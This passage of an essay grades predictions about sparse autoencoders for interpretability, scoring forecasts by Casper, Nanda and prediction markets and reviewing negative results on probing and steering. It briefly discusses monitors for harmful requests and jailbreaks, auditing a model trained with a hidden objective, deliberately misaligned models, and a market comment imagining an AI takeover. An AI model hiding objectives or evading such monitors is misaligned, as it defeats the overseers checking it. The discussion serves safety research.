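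Marks thought a fair test would have a person use the labels to decide which latents a probe may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on a small scale, using a language model instead of a person. For three datasets with shifted test data, OpenAI's o1 ranked eight latents by relevance, and the team removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two datasets, but all eight latents seemed necessary on the third. The improvements were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Three datasets are too few to refute Marks, but the result gives his proposal little support.

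The two men were partly discussing different hopes for SAEs. Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough tool, and thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. He later granted that people who had seen SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety should probably change their views a lot. His defence also supports the listing claim more than the monitoring claim. If even a perfect dictionary would lose to a linear probe, losing to one is weak evidence about whether a dictionary is complete, but a developer should still use the probe for monitoring.

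### The grades

The weak claim is met, though it set a low bar. Probes that use a modest number of latents can detect harmful requests, and changing a latent's activation reliably changes what models write. OpenAI had hoped for practical use in the short term, but its evidence from the persona latent comes from models it had deliberately made misaligned.

The strong claim fails for monitoring. Across 113 datasets, adding SAE probes to a practitioner's usual methods brought no benefit on average, and the wins on individual datasets were too unpredictable to use. The claim holds partly for steering. Latents beat the baselines at preventing regular expressions, and they steer better than linear probes, which steer poorly. But latents lose to prompting in every broad comparison covered here, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results don't yet show that well-chosen latents match fine-tuning on the same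 concepts.

The strong claim counts as partly met, and even that grade is generous because SAEs lose most of their comparisons with other methods. A developer who has labelled data or can give a clear instruction has little reason to use an SAE for monitoring or steering. It is still unclear whether SAEs help when neither is available. The most useful next experiment would be to test whether an SAE can remove a cue that can't be removed by deleting individual words.

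## Scoring the forecasts that carried probabilities

Hardly anyone who wrote about SAEs in 2023 and 2024 said how likely they thought success was. Stephen Casper did so twice, giving probabilities in May 2024 for ten things that Anthropic might do in its next SAE paper, and in October for eight things that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind might do. Traders on prediction markets also put odds on a few questions about SAEs. Forecasts with probabilities are harder to reinterpret afterwards than general hopes, although the wording of the questions often leaves room for argument.

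### The ten predictions of May 2024

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 100%.

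Casper published his predictions on 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out. Their full wording is on the page of a later Manifold betting question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The verdicts in the table are Casper's, but he gave no Brier score, so the squared errors and the calculations that follow are not his.

| What Anthropic might do in the paper | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
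|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Steer the model with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tune the model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
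| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in that data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Find and fix a new fault that was absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, without having seen examples | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

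The errors add up to 0.2226, so the mean is about 0.022, less than a tenth of what answering 50% throughout would have earned.

The score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the questions were easy. Casper expected the three things at the top of the table because researchers had done all of them before. The other seven were mostly attempts to show that SAEs could compete with other techniques, and for several he named the technique to beat, such as a non-sparse autoencoder for anomaly detection. Someone who gave those first three 85% and the other seven 15% would have scored 0.0225, practically the same as he did. His finer distinctions, such as 25% for one repair and 5% for another, made no visible difference to the score, and ten forecasts are too few to tell whether they were any good.

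Casper pointed out that all his probabilities were on the right side of 50%. That is a weak test, since he could have passed it by saying 51% and 49%, which would have scored 0.24. If his probabilities had been exactly right, he should have expected an average score of about 0.10. He did much better because none of the outcomes he considered unlikely happened, which could mean that his probabilities for them were too high or that he was lucky.

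Casper also graded his own forecasts. When a reader asked in the discussion of the paper whether its steering experiments counted as a practical task, he replied that they counted as a demonstration, but not as fixing a harmful behaviour, because the team had chosen convenient examples and hadn't compared its edits with any baseline. This standard is reasonable, but in May he had described the comparison as what would make such a repair useful, and a more lenient grader might have given credit for the repair alone. That change would have more than tripled his score, to 0.072.

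### What the score of −0.74 means

Casper also used his probabilities to score the paper. It earned $1-p$ points for each thing on the list that Anthropic did and lost $p$ points for each thing that it didn't. Adding these up gives the number of successes minus the number he had expected:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(o_i-p_i)=3-3.74=-0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations. He was also becoming concerned that Anthropic's recent interpretability work might have more to do with "safety washing", or doing research to look responsible, than with practical safety.

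This measure is useless for judging a forecaster. Someone who had given every item a probability of zero would have made the paper score +3, despite being badly wrong about three things. It can show whether a paper exceeded somebody's expectations, but only if the difference is large compared with ordinary luck. If the ten items were independent and Casper's probabilities were right, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of:

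$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i(1-p_i)}=\sqrt{1.04}\approx 1.02$$

The shortfall is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic would have achieved three or fewer items about 43% of the time, so the result is not very surprising.

The items probably weren't independent, either. A team that compares one use of SAEs with baselines is likely to compare others, while a team that mainly wants to know whether SAEs work on a large model may make no such comparisons. That makes very low and very high totals more likely, which further weakens the evidence. If the disputed verdict had counted the steering experiments as fixing a harmful behaviour, the paper would have scored +0.26, exceeding Casper's expectations by his own measure.

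He may have been right that the paper did little for safety in practice, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged. But his case rests on the paper's contents, not on the −0.74. One defender replied that finding out how SAEs scale was important, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment.

### Five tiers of rigour and a more hopeful list

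In October 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers:

1. *Pontification*: researchers claim to have interpreted a model by definition, or by looking at results and asserting a hypothesis.
2. *Basic science*: they use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and check that it comes true.
3. *Streetlight or toy demonstrations*: they do a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or with examples chosen because they work. (The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.)
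4. *Useful engineering*: they show convincingly that interpretability does a useful task better than other machine learning techniques.
5. *Net safety benefit*: they show that it also reduces risks by more than it helps to make AI more powerful.

He put Golden Gate Claude high in the third tier, along with work by Marks and others on removing gender from a classifier. He thought researchers had barely reached the fourth tier, and his example did not involve SAEs. A team had extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Nothing had reached the fifth tier, and he argued that unless something did, the field would have been a waste for safety.

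The tiers make it clear what Casper's forecasts were about. His May list mostly asked whether Anthropic would get from the third tier to the fourth. In October he expected that SAE research might soon do so, and he made eight new predictions covering all three companies at once. Each required the SAE method to be competitive with suitable alternatives in a fair comparison, and another kind of dictionary learning would also count. Seven of the eight resemble something on the earlier list:

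| What one of the companies might do, competitively | October 2024 | Closest item in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 60% | 25% |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% | None |
| Detect anomalies | 20% | 15% |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour clearly absent from the SAE's training data | 15% | 5% |
| Fine-tune the model through its latents | 15% | 20% |
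| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 15% | 5% |
| Attack the model through its latents, or train it to resist such attacks | 10% | 10% |
| Make the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the SAE's training data | 10% | 20% |

The matches are loose, but Casper had become more optimistic. The probabilities for the seven items with a counterpart add up to 1.45, compared with 1.00 in May. Some increase makes sense because there were now three companies instead of one.

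Casper's jump from 25% to 60% is harder to justify, and a little odd coming from one of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's publicity. In May, he had written that a repair of this kind would need to compete with screening the training data, and that he didn't think it would. By his own grading, Anthropic's paper did nothing to change that. Since then, he had seen a series of demonstrations that he placed in the third tier, and had formed the impression, from reading between the lines, that Nanda and colleagues were working on practical uses. These are reasons to expect attempts, but much weaker reasons to expect them to succeed.

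### Shah's objection and the grades by date

Casper planned to grade the October list when the next SAE paper from any of the three companies appeared. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this was "a really fragile resolution criterion". He said that if his team got good results on any one of the eight items, it would probably publish them alone instead of waiting for more. It might also publish a general scientific test of SAEs, a negative result, a practical use that wasn't on the list, or one without baselines. The probabilities added up to 165%, and Shah thought the total should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from Google DeepMind. He recommended asking how likely each item was to happen by a specific date.

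Casper replied that 165% meant he expected 1.65 items from the next paper on average, which didn't seem too crazy to him. He conceded that Shah had a point, and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Another reader suggested that Casper meant the next big paper, about as newsworthy as the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, and that such a paper wouldn't be a negative result.

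Five months later, Google DeepMind published a prominent negative result, in which Smith and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Another candidate for the next big paper, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came out the same month. In it, three of four teams discovered what researchers had hidden in a model, using SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. This was a practical use of SAEs, but it wasn't on Casper's list, which requires someone to find harmful behaviour and then fix it. Two of the possibilities Shah had named therefore came true in the same month. Casper doesn't appear to have published a grading of the October list.

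One year is a natural deadline, since two of the prediction markets on SAEs also used it. By October 2025, no published work from the three companies clearly satisfied any of the eight predictions. The closest was OpenAI's study of the toxic persona latent, where subtracting the latent's direction suppressed misbehaviour in GPT-4o. A lenient grader could count this as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. On a strict reading it falls short, because OpenAI had caused the misbehaviour itself and the experiment didn't include the comparison Casper required between steering and fine-tuning or unlearning methods.

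| Grading by October 2025 | Successes | Brier score | Successes minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 8 | 0.066 | −1.65 |
| Lenient about the toxic persona latent | 1 of 8 | 0.041 | −0.65 |

Both Brier scores are still good compared with 0.25 because, as in May, most of the probabilities were low and most of the events didn't happen. On the strict grading, the 60% forecast accounts for more than two thirds of the total error. A forecast of 10% for every event would have scored 0.010.

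If we again treat the items as independent, Casper's probabilities imply only about a 13% chance of no successes. This result is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic than the May result was that the paper was disappointing, but it still isn't very strong. Successes should also have been more likely over a year than in a single paper, because the companies had more chances.

Moving the deadline into 2026 doesn't change the strict grades. Anthropic used latents in its audits of Claude, but mainly to investigate behaviour rather than to compete with other methods at repairing it. *Steering LLMs?* offers evidence that selected latents can steer better than some baselines, but the paper comes from outside the three companies and concerns the topics of forum posts.

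### Nanda's question about baselines

Neel Nanda posted the most useful forecasting question of the period on Metaculus in 2024. He asked whether anyone would use SAEs, or another dictionary learning technique, to beat baselines on a downstream task within the next year. A downstream task is one that people care about for reasons other than interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests.

The forecast was at 63% when Casper published his October list. He called this surprisingly low and advised his readers to bet on a higher number. He also praised the ground rules for defining exactly what would count as a game-changing advance.

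It is unclear how the question resolved. A forecast of 63% scores 0.14 if the answer is yes and 0.40 if it is no. Casper's higher forecast would have scored better on a yes and worse on a no. Much of the evidence from that year pointed to no. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAE probes, and in AxBench, prompting steered models better than SAE latents did. But latents had beaten the baselines at keeping regular expressions out of a model's output, and someone who considered one narrow success enough could have argued for yes.

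The answer also depends on which tasks count. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) accepts the negative results on probing and steering, but argues that SAEs are the wrong tool for both because people already know which concept they want. Its suggested uses include auditing, and research in the social and health sciences.

Nanda came to a similar view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* he calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses, but says they did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when the concept was already known. Given the evidence that followed, the probability for a question limited to known concepts should have been below 63%. It might have been higher for a question that also counted discovery, but someone would have had to choose a baseline for discovery.

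### Smaller markets on Casper's list and on SAE training

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned Casper's May list into a market on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Traders bet on whether at least eight of the ten items would be publicly accomplished by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The model could score up to 20 points below Sonnet on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Anyone's work could count, which avoided the problem Shah later raised about a single paper.

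Manifold showed a 16% chance in April 2025, after 15 people had traded. When the deadline passed, Mowshowitz wrote that he presumed the answer was no and gave people a few days to argue otherwise. The market resolved to no on 2 June.

The market's April price of 16% gets a good score, 0.026, but a no was already likely because only about a month remained and the threshold was very high. Anthropic had already done three of the items, so a yes required five of the seven harder ones. If the items were independent and had the probabilities Casper originally gave for a single paper, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand. A year of work by the whole field should raise that chance considerably, but 16% still looks too high so close to the deadline. The outcome would have been the same with anywhere from three to seven successes, so it is weak evidence of how much progress there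 had been.

In April 2024, Anthropic published changes to how it trained SAEs. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind later asked on Manifold, *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* The market would resolve to yes if SAEs trained this way gave equally interpretable latents at most of the tested places in one of three open models: Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B or Mistral-7B.

Conmy's rule required a statistically significant result, at a threshold of 10% because he and his colleagues had found 5% hard to reach without many samples. Requiring significance was a flaw that forecasters could easily miss, because the market was about whether two methods were equal, and an ordinary significance test can show that they differ but not that they are equal. In September 2024 the market's price was 50%, with two traders and 20 units of play money traded, so the price carried almost no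 information. The market's outcome is unclear.

Two related markets had more definite prices. The first implied a 63% chance that Gated SAEs were better than SAEs with Anthropic's updates, and the second a 64% chance that the two sets of improvements worked together. "Better" was already ambiguous by that summer, when Gated SAEs beat Anthropic's standard ones on reconstruction but not noticeably on interpretability.

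The Manifold market *Is superposition true?* concerns the theory behind SAEs. It defines superposition as the claim that a GPT-like model's activations are a compressed representation of sparse, interpretable features, and that a linear function maps the features to the activations. The creator planned to resolve the market by poll. The evidence would favour yes if researchers often succeeded in using this assumption to understand models, and no if they found interpretable features that aren't linear or if the field abandoned this research.

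The evidence can support both answers. Researchers have found many usable latents with SAEs, but the circular arrangement of weekdays may count as a feature that a single direction can't capture. The market stood at 46% in December 2025 with eight traders. A poll would measure what voters believe about superposition, and researchers can move to other work for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

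### Yudkowsky's question about unfamiliar patterns

In the largest of these markets, Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether anyone would find inside a language model a pattern whose meaning researchers in AI and cognitive science didn't know in 2006. This question is much broader than the others, since a pattern found by any method counts, including SAEs.

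Yudkowsky wants to know whether anyone will understand a part of what lets language models do things that older AI could not. An example added in January 2025 was talking like a person. He explains the idea with an experiment in which researchers altered a model so that it treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Locating that fact wouldn't count, because programmers could write down which city a tower is in long before 2006. The altered model could also give directions from Berlin to the tower's new location, and nobody had found out how it did that. Finding map coordinates inside a model wouldn't count either, however impressive the work, because video games used them long ago. Nor would finding a known algorithm, such as one that classifies things by their nearest neighbours.

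This is a hard test for SAEs because a latent gets a good label when a person or a language model recognises what its activating texts have in common. The best-labelled latents therefore tend to stand for concepts that people already had. The latent for base64-encoded plain text surprised its discoverers, but both base64 and plain text were familiar in 2006. A dictionary could have a million accurate labels without giving Yudkowsky a reason to resolve the market to yes. The more promising places to look are latents that matter to the model's output but that nobody can label, and the ways familiar latents work together.

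The Manifold market gave this a 26% chance on 9 May 2026, after 789 people had traded. That forecast would score 0.07 if the market resolves to no and 0.55 if yes. Yudkowsky will resolve the market by his own judgement, so traders have to predict both what researchers will find and whether he will accept it as new.

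## What forecasters of interpretability research can learn

The four claims about SAEs mostly held up in their weak versions but not in their strong ones. Few people had firmly predicted the strong versions, so it would be unfair to treat each failure as a wrong forecast. But many researchers chose their projects as if those versions were fairly likely, and the same reasoning could mislead people about the next method.

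### Why the strong claims looked likely

Solving the current obstacle may still leave others. In 2023 the main obstacle was superposition. SAEs made real progress on it, and Anthropic suggested that the next problem was mainly engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed what still keeps people from reverse-engineering a whole model. The list includes a harder form of superposition, spread across layers, and two problems that would remain even if superposition were solved. First, models now reason at length and use tools, so there is far more computation to follow, and it differs from run to run. Second, when a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.

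This diagnosis fits Anthropic's sentence about engineering well, but not Olah's essay from the same year, because he had identified scalability as a separate problem from the start.

Another mistake is to treat a training measure as evidence of usefulness. Google DeepMind's team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether SAEs could turn any activation into something people can interpret. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 that if an SAE preserves 90% of a model's performance, nobody knows whether that is good or bad for catching deception, or whether 99% would be enough. Training measures still have some value, since larger dictionaries did better on some other tests of GPT-2 small. But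 a forecaster who sees these measures improve should raise the probability of a practical success only a little.

Ignoring baselines probably did the most damage. The Google DeepMind team admits that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, contrastive vectors did about as well as SAE latents, and the Google DeepMind team calls a vector made from a single pair of prompts the best method. Even a tie counts against the prediction, because SAEs need a large dictionary, while a contrastive vector can be made from two sentences. The team also cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better than the alternatives for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

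Baselines also improve once somebody works on them. Forecasters should therefore compare a new technique with the best simple method a motivated rival could build, which may be much stronger than the baseline in the paper that introduces the technique.

### A chain of modest doubts

Forecasts also go wrong when they leave out steps. Suppose someone in late 2023 wanted to forecast whether an AI company would publicly use SAE latents to detect harmful requests in its main product by the end of 2026, because they outperformed simpler methods. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that all the steps above it have happened.

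| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs give interpretable latents on the company's model | 90% | 90% |
| The dictionary has latents for the relevant kinds of harm | 80% | 72% |
| The latents still respond when users disguise their requests in new ways | 80% | 58% |
| A monitor built on them beats the best simple method | 60% | 35% |
| It costs little enough to run on every conversation | 80% | 28% |
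| The company adopts it and tells the public | 80% | 22% |

Each step is more likely than not to succeed, but the probability that they all succeed is 22%. Someone who considered only whether the method would scale would have said 90%. The fifth step is easy to forget, but Nanda pointed out that if a monitor doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google would have to pay for it.

Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests shows where such a chain can break. According to Nanda, the sparse autoencoder had no latent for harmful intent itself, only latents for several related concepts. The chain was therefore already weak at the second step, before the linear probe outperformed the sparse autoencoder at the fourth.

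If each step were ten percentage points more likely, the total would rise from 22% to 46%. Multiplying can also make a forecaster too pessimistic, because it covers only one way of reaching one result. If there were eight independent tasks with the same 22% chance, SAEs would succeed at one or more of them about 86% of the time. Real tasks aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, sceptics can be right about nearly every particular use of a method while optimists are right that it will be useful for something, which is roughly what happened with SAEs.

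### How the participants revised their views

Nanda described his change of mind as going "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". A few years earlier, he had thought there was some chance of understanding everything important inside a model, and that it was worth trying even though the attempt might well fall short. By 2025, he had exchanged a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" for a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He had also once thought SAEs could be a game changer, but now considered them fairly useful and the right tool only for some jobs.

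He still had favourite successes, both in cases where nobody knew in advance what they were looking for. In Anthropic's auditing game, one participant in New York used an SAE to find the model's hidden goal before teammates on the west coast had started work. In another study, researchers used SAEs to suggest why people click on some newspaper headlines and not others, and the SAEs worked better, faster and more cheaply than established methods.

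The most useful part of the interview for forecasters is Nanda's remark that he now has much less confidence in his ability to predict which "fancy techniques" will matter. His remedy was to pick a task, try every method anyone can think of, and then improve whatever works. His team adopted this approach as policy in its December statement. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet. The team answered the objection that this amounts to giving up with "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

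Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. His view is interesting because SAEs hadn't helped his own research and he had paid little attention to them at the height of the excitement, so he had no hopes to be disappointed. He attributes much of their popularity to Nanda's charisma and to the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If he is right, the large number of SAE papers in 2024 was weaker evidence for the method than it seemed, because many of their authors had become enthusiastic through the same person.

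Garriga-Alonso believes that SAEs "kind of work now, and promise to work quite well in the future". Some of his ideas for improving them are engineering changes, such as letting earlier tokens help decide which latents are active. Another idea, replacing the theory that features are directions, would be new science. His optimism is a reasonable motive for research, but as a forecast it has the same flaw as the hopes of 2023, because he gives no date and doesn't define "quite well".

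Anthropic's closest thing to a retrospective is an entry in its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety goals it has completed or dropped. In February 2026, the company set a goal for its alignment assessments, which check how its models tend to behave, to use interpretability by 1 October in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this. On 19 October it retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of the assessments and appeared in all recent system cards, but that it had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended.

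The update doesn't address whether interpretability revealed anything that behavioural tests would have missed. That part of the goal needed a baseline, which Anthropic had never specified.

Another goal in the same archive is much easier to grade. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. The company ran its automated system on eight bounty questions and three generations of its classifiers, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. Anthropic was judging its own work, which is a weakness, but it is clear what would have counted as failure.

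### Whether the sceptics were calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Most of the sceptics gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be assessed. Segerie, who called enumerative safety doomed in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, was right about the direction, but someone who expects every ambitious project to fail would also have been right, without any insight into SAEs.

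Casper is the sceptic whose numbers can be checked. His October 2024 list was too hopeful, so his record doesn't suggest that sceptics were too gloomy. As a group, the sceptics were more accurate about the strong claims, but there is little evidence that they knew how confident to be.

Segerie's view that it is probably better to do without interpretability also doesn't distinguish detecting a known problem from discovering an unknown one, and SAEs have been considerably better at discovery. He didn't foresee how useful a model's activations would be to people who didn't try to understand them fully. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of one of the two SAE papers of 2023, later worked at Anthropic on linear probes that detect requests for help with biological weapons or cybercrime in frontier models. Some people wouldn't call a linear probe interpretability, but anyone who had concluded from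 Segerie's essay that looking inside models was pointless would have passed over a safeguard that takes little compute.

### Earlier methods as a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have succeeded before. An obvious comparison for SAEs is saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most influenced a model's answer. These maps can look persuasive because the marked pixels often trace the object in the picture. Guide Labs' *Interpretable Intelligence* shows the output of fifteen saliency methods on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for a map to explain. It then argues that SAEs have the same problem, citing a study in which SAEs with random components matched fully trained ones on interpretability, probing and editing. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this argument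 because it promotes models designed to be understandable from the start. Still, the saliency example closely resembles Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the general danger that a false but convincing explanation will give people confidence they shouldn't have.

Nanda gave Wiblin a different example, which Yudkowsky had also discussed: a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave sensible directions to the tower, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one fact with another. Later work suggested that they had only added a very strong association with Rome, without removing the old fact. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The original result was real and taught people something about how models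 store facts, but the obvious interpretation overstated what the edit had done.

Two cases are too few for a base rate, and they come to mind because they disappointed people. A list of successes has the opposite bias. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an attribution method, a close relative of saliency maps, to find the best image classifier of its time, and that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a type of language model that rivals the transformer. A proper base rate would require listing every interpretability method that drew wide attention in, say, 2015 to 2020, and checking how each one turned out against what people hoped for it in its first year.

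Until someone does that, the old cases support only the prediction that when a new method produces a striking demonstration, harder tests will probably show that the demonstration means less than people first thought. The cases aren't enough to estimate how likely the method is to be useful eventually.

### What a single method can't settle

The SAE record has similar limits. All four claims concern one method, and one fault can make several of them fail at once. If a dictionary lacks a concept, a reviewer can't list it, an auditor can't find it and a monitor can't watch for it. The failures of the strong claims are therefore closer to one observation than to four independent ones.

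Researchers' decisions also affect the outcomes. Nanda said he wrote the March 2025 announcement of his team's negative results slightly provocatively, to help move the field away from SAEs. To the extent that this worked, later results were poorer because fewer people were trying to improve the method. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. SAEs had already had a year of intense work, but someone can always claim that another year would have brought them level with linear probes. Nanda thought this claim might be true and called it "kind of an unfalsifiable position".

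A project can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail. Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's paper about the GPT-4 dictionary, made this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after the statement from Google DeepMind. He wants to understand neural networks fully, admits that this "might not even be possible", and thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. For example, a 3% chance of something worth 100 is worth 3 on average, while a 60% chance of something worth 4 is worth only 2.4. But nobody knows the real probability or value of success, and both are easy to inflate. One commenter thought the goal was unattainable in principle, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person could hold all of it in mind.

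Critics of Google DeepMind's new approach worry about the research it filters out. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would be useful within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge every method against baselines, the surviving methods will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a fair warning about choosing research projects, but a much weaker argument against using baselines in forecasts, because a company that needs a monitor will compare methods against baselines anyway.

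### Two forecasts that are still open

Gao has also discussed a prediction market on whether there will be a fully understood model by 2028. A reader asked what would happen if an AI took over, solved the problem for itself and perhaps shared the answer with some captive humans. The market's creator admitted not having considered this when writing the question, then ruled that a solution would count even if AI assistants did much of the work, and that the market would probably be cancelled, or perhaps resolve to no, if an AI killed everyone first. This far-fetched scenario exposed an ordinary gap in the question, which hadn't specified who has to understand the model.

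The larger problem is the word "fully". Gao concedes that full understanding has no watertight definition, but he proposes tests that could stand in for one. One test, which his team tried on GPT-2 small, is whether a model works as well as before when it runs on activations rebuilt from explanations. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. With so little time left before 2028, a probability of a few percent seems high.

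Other markets are even vaguer. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33%, with eight traders and a closing date in 2055. A reader can't tell whether the traders thought a third of the work was done or saw a one-in-three chance of finishing it.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. The two descriptions are nearly the same, but he offered to bet only on the later date, so the 2027 goal was probably closer to an ambition than to what he expected.

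Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which Anthropic had found about 30 million, and he acknowledged a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value". But he also felt that the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way, largely because of new results on circuits. This feeling deserves some suspicion, because SAEs had prompted similar optimism in 2023, when they made the remaining work look like engineering.

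By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had no new alignment goal in place of the one it had retired. The company said it was still thinking about which goals would be most effective. The goal for 2027 also remains ungradable as Amodei wrote it, but a few additions would fix that:

| | Amodei's wording | A version that people could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "By 2027" | Results are public by 31 December 2027 |
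| Threshold | "Reliably detect most model problems" | Out of 30 versions of a flagship model with a planted problem, auditors name the problem correctly in at least 20. They raise at most one false alarm on 10 clean versions |
| Baseline | None | They find at least five more problems than an equally skilled team with the same time and data but no access to activations |
| Judge | None | An outside body plants the problems and publishes every result |
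| Probability | None | 8%, or about 25% if someone runs the test |

The threshold of 20 out of 30 makes a lucky pass unlikely, because a team that can find only half of such problems would reach it about 5% of the time. Without the baseline, auditors could pass by reading the model's answers and never looking at its activations.

The probabilities are rough judgements, made by multiplying the chances of each step, as in the earlier chain. Auditing games have gone fairly well, so the auditors might have a 60% chance of reaching the threshold. Beating a strong rival team by five is harder because simpler methods have kept catching up, and 40% seems reasonable even for auditors who reach the threshold. Together these give about 25%. The chance that anyone runs such a test in time is perhaps one in three, because Anthropic did less of this kind of testing in 2026 than it had planned, and an outside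 judge would need a company's cooperation. That lowers the total to 8%. If a large AI company announced that it would take part, the estimate would immediately rise most of the way to 25%.
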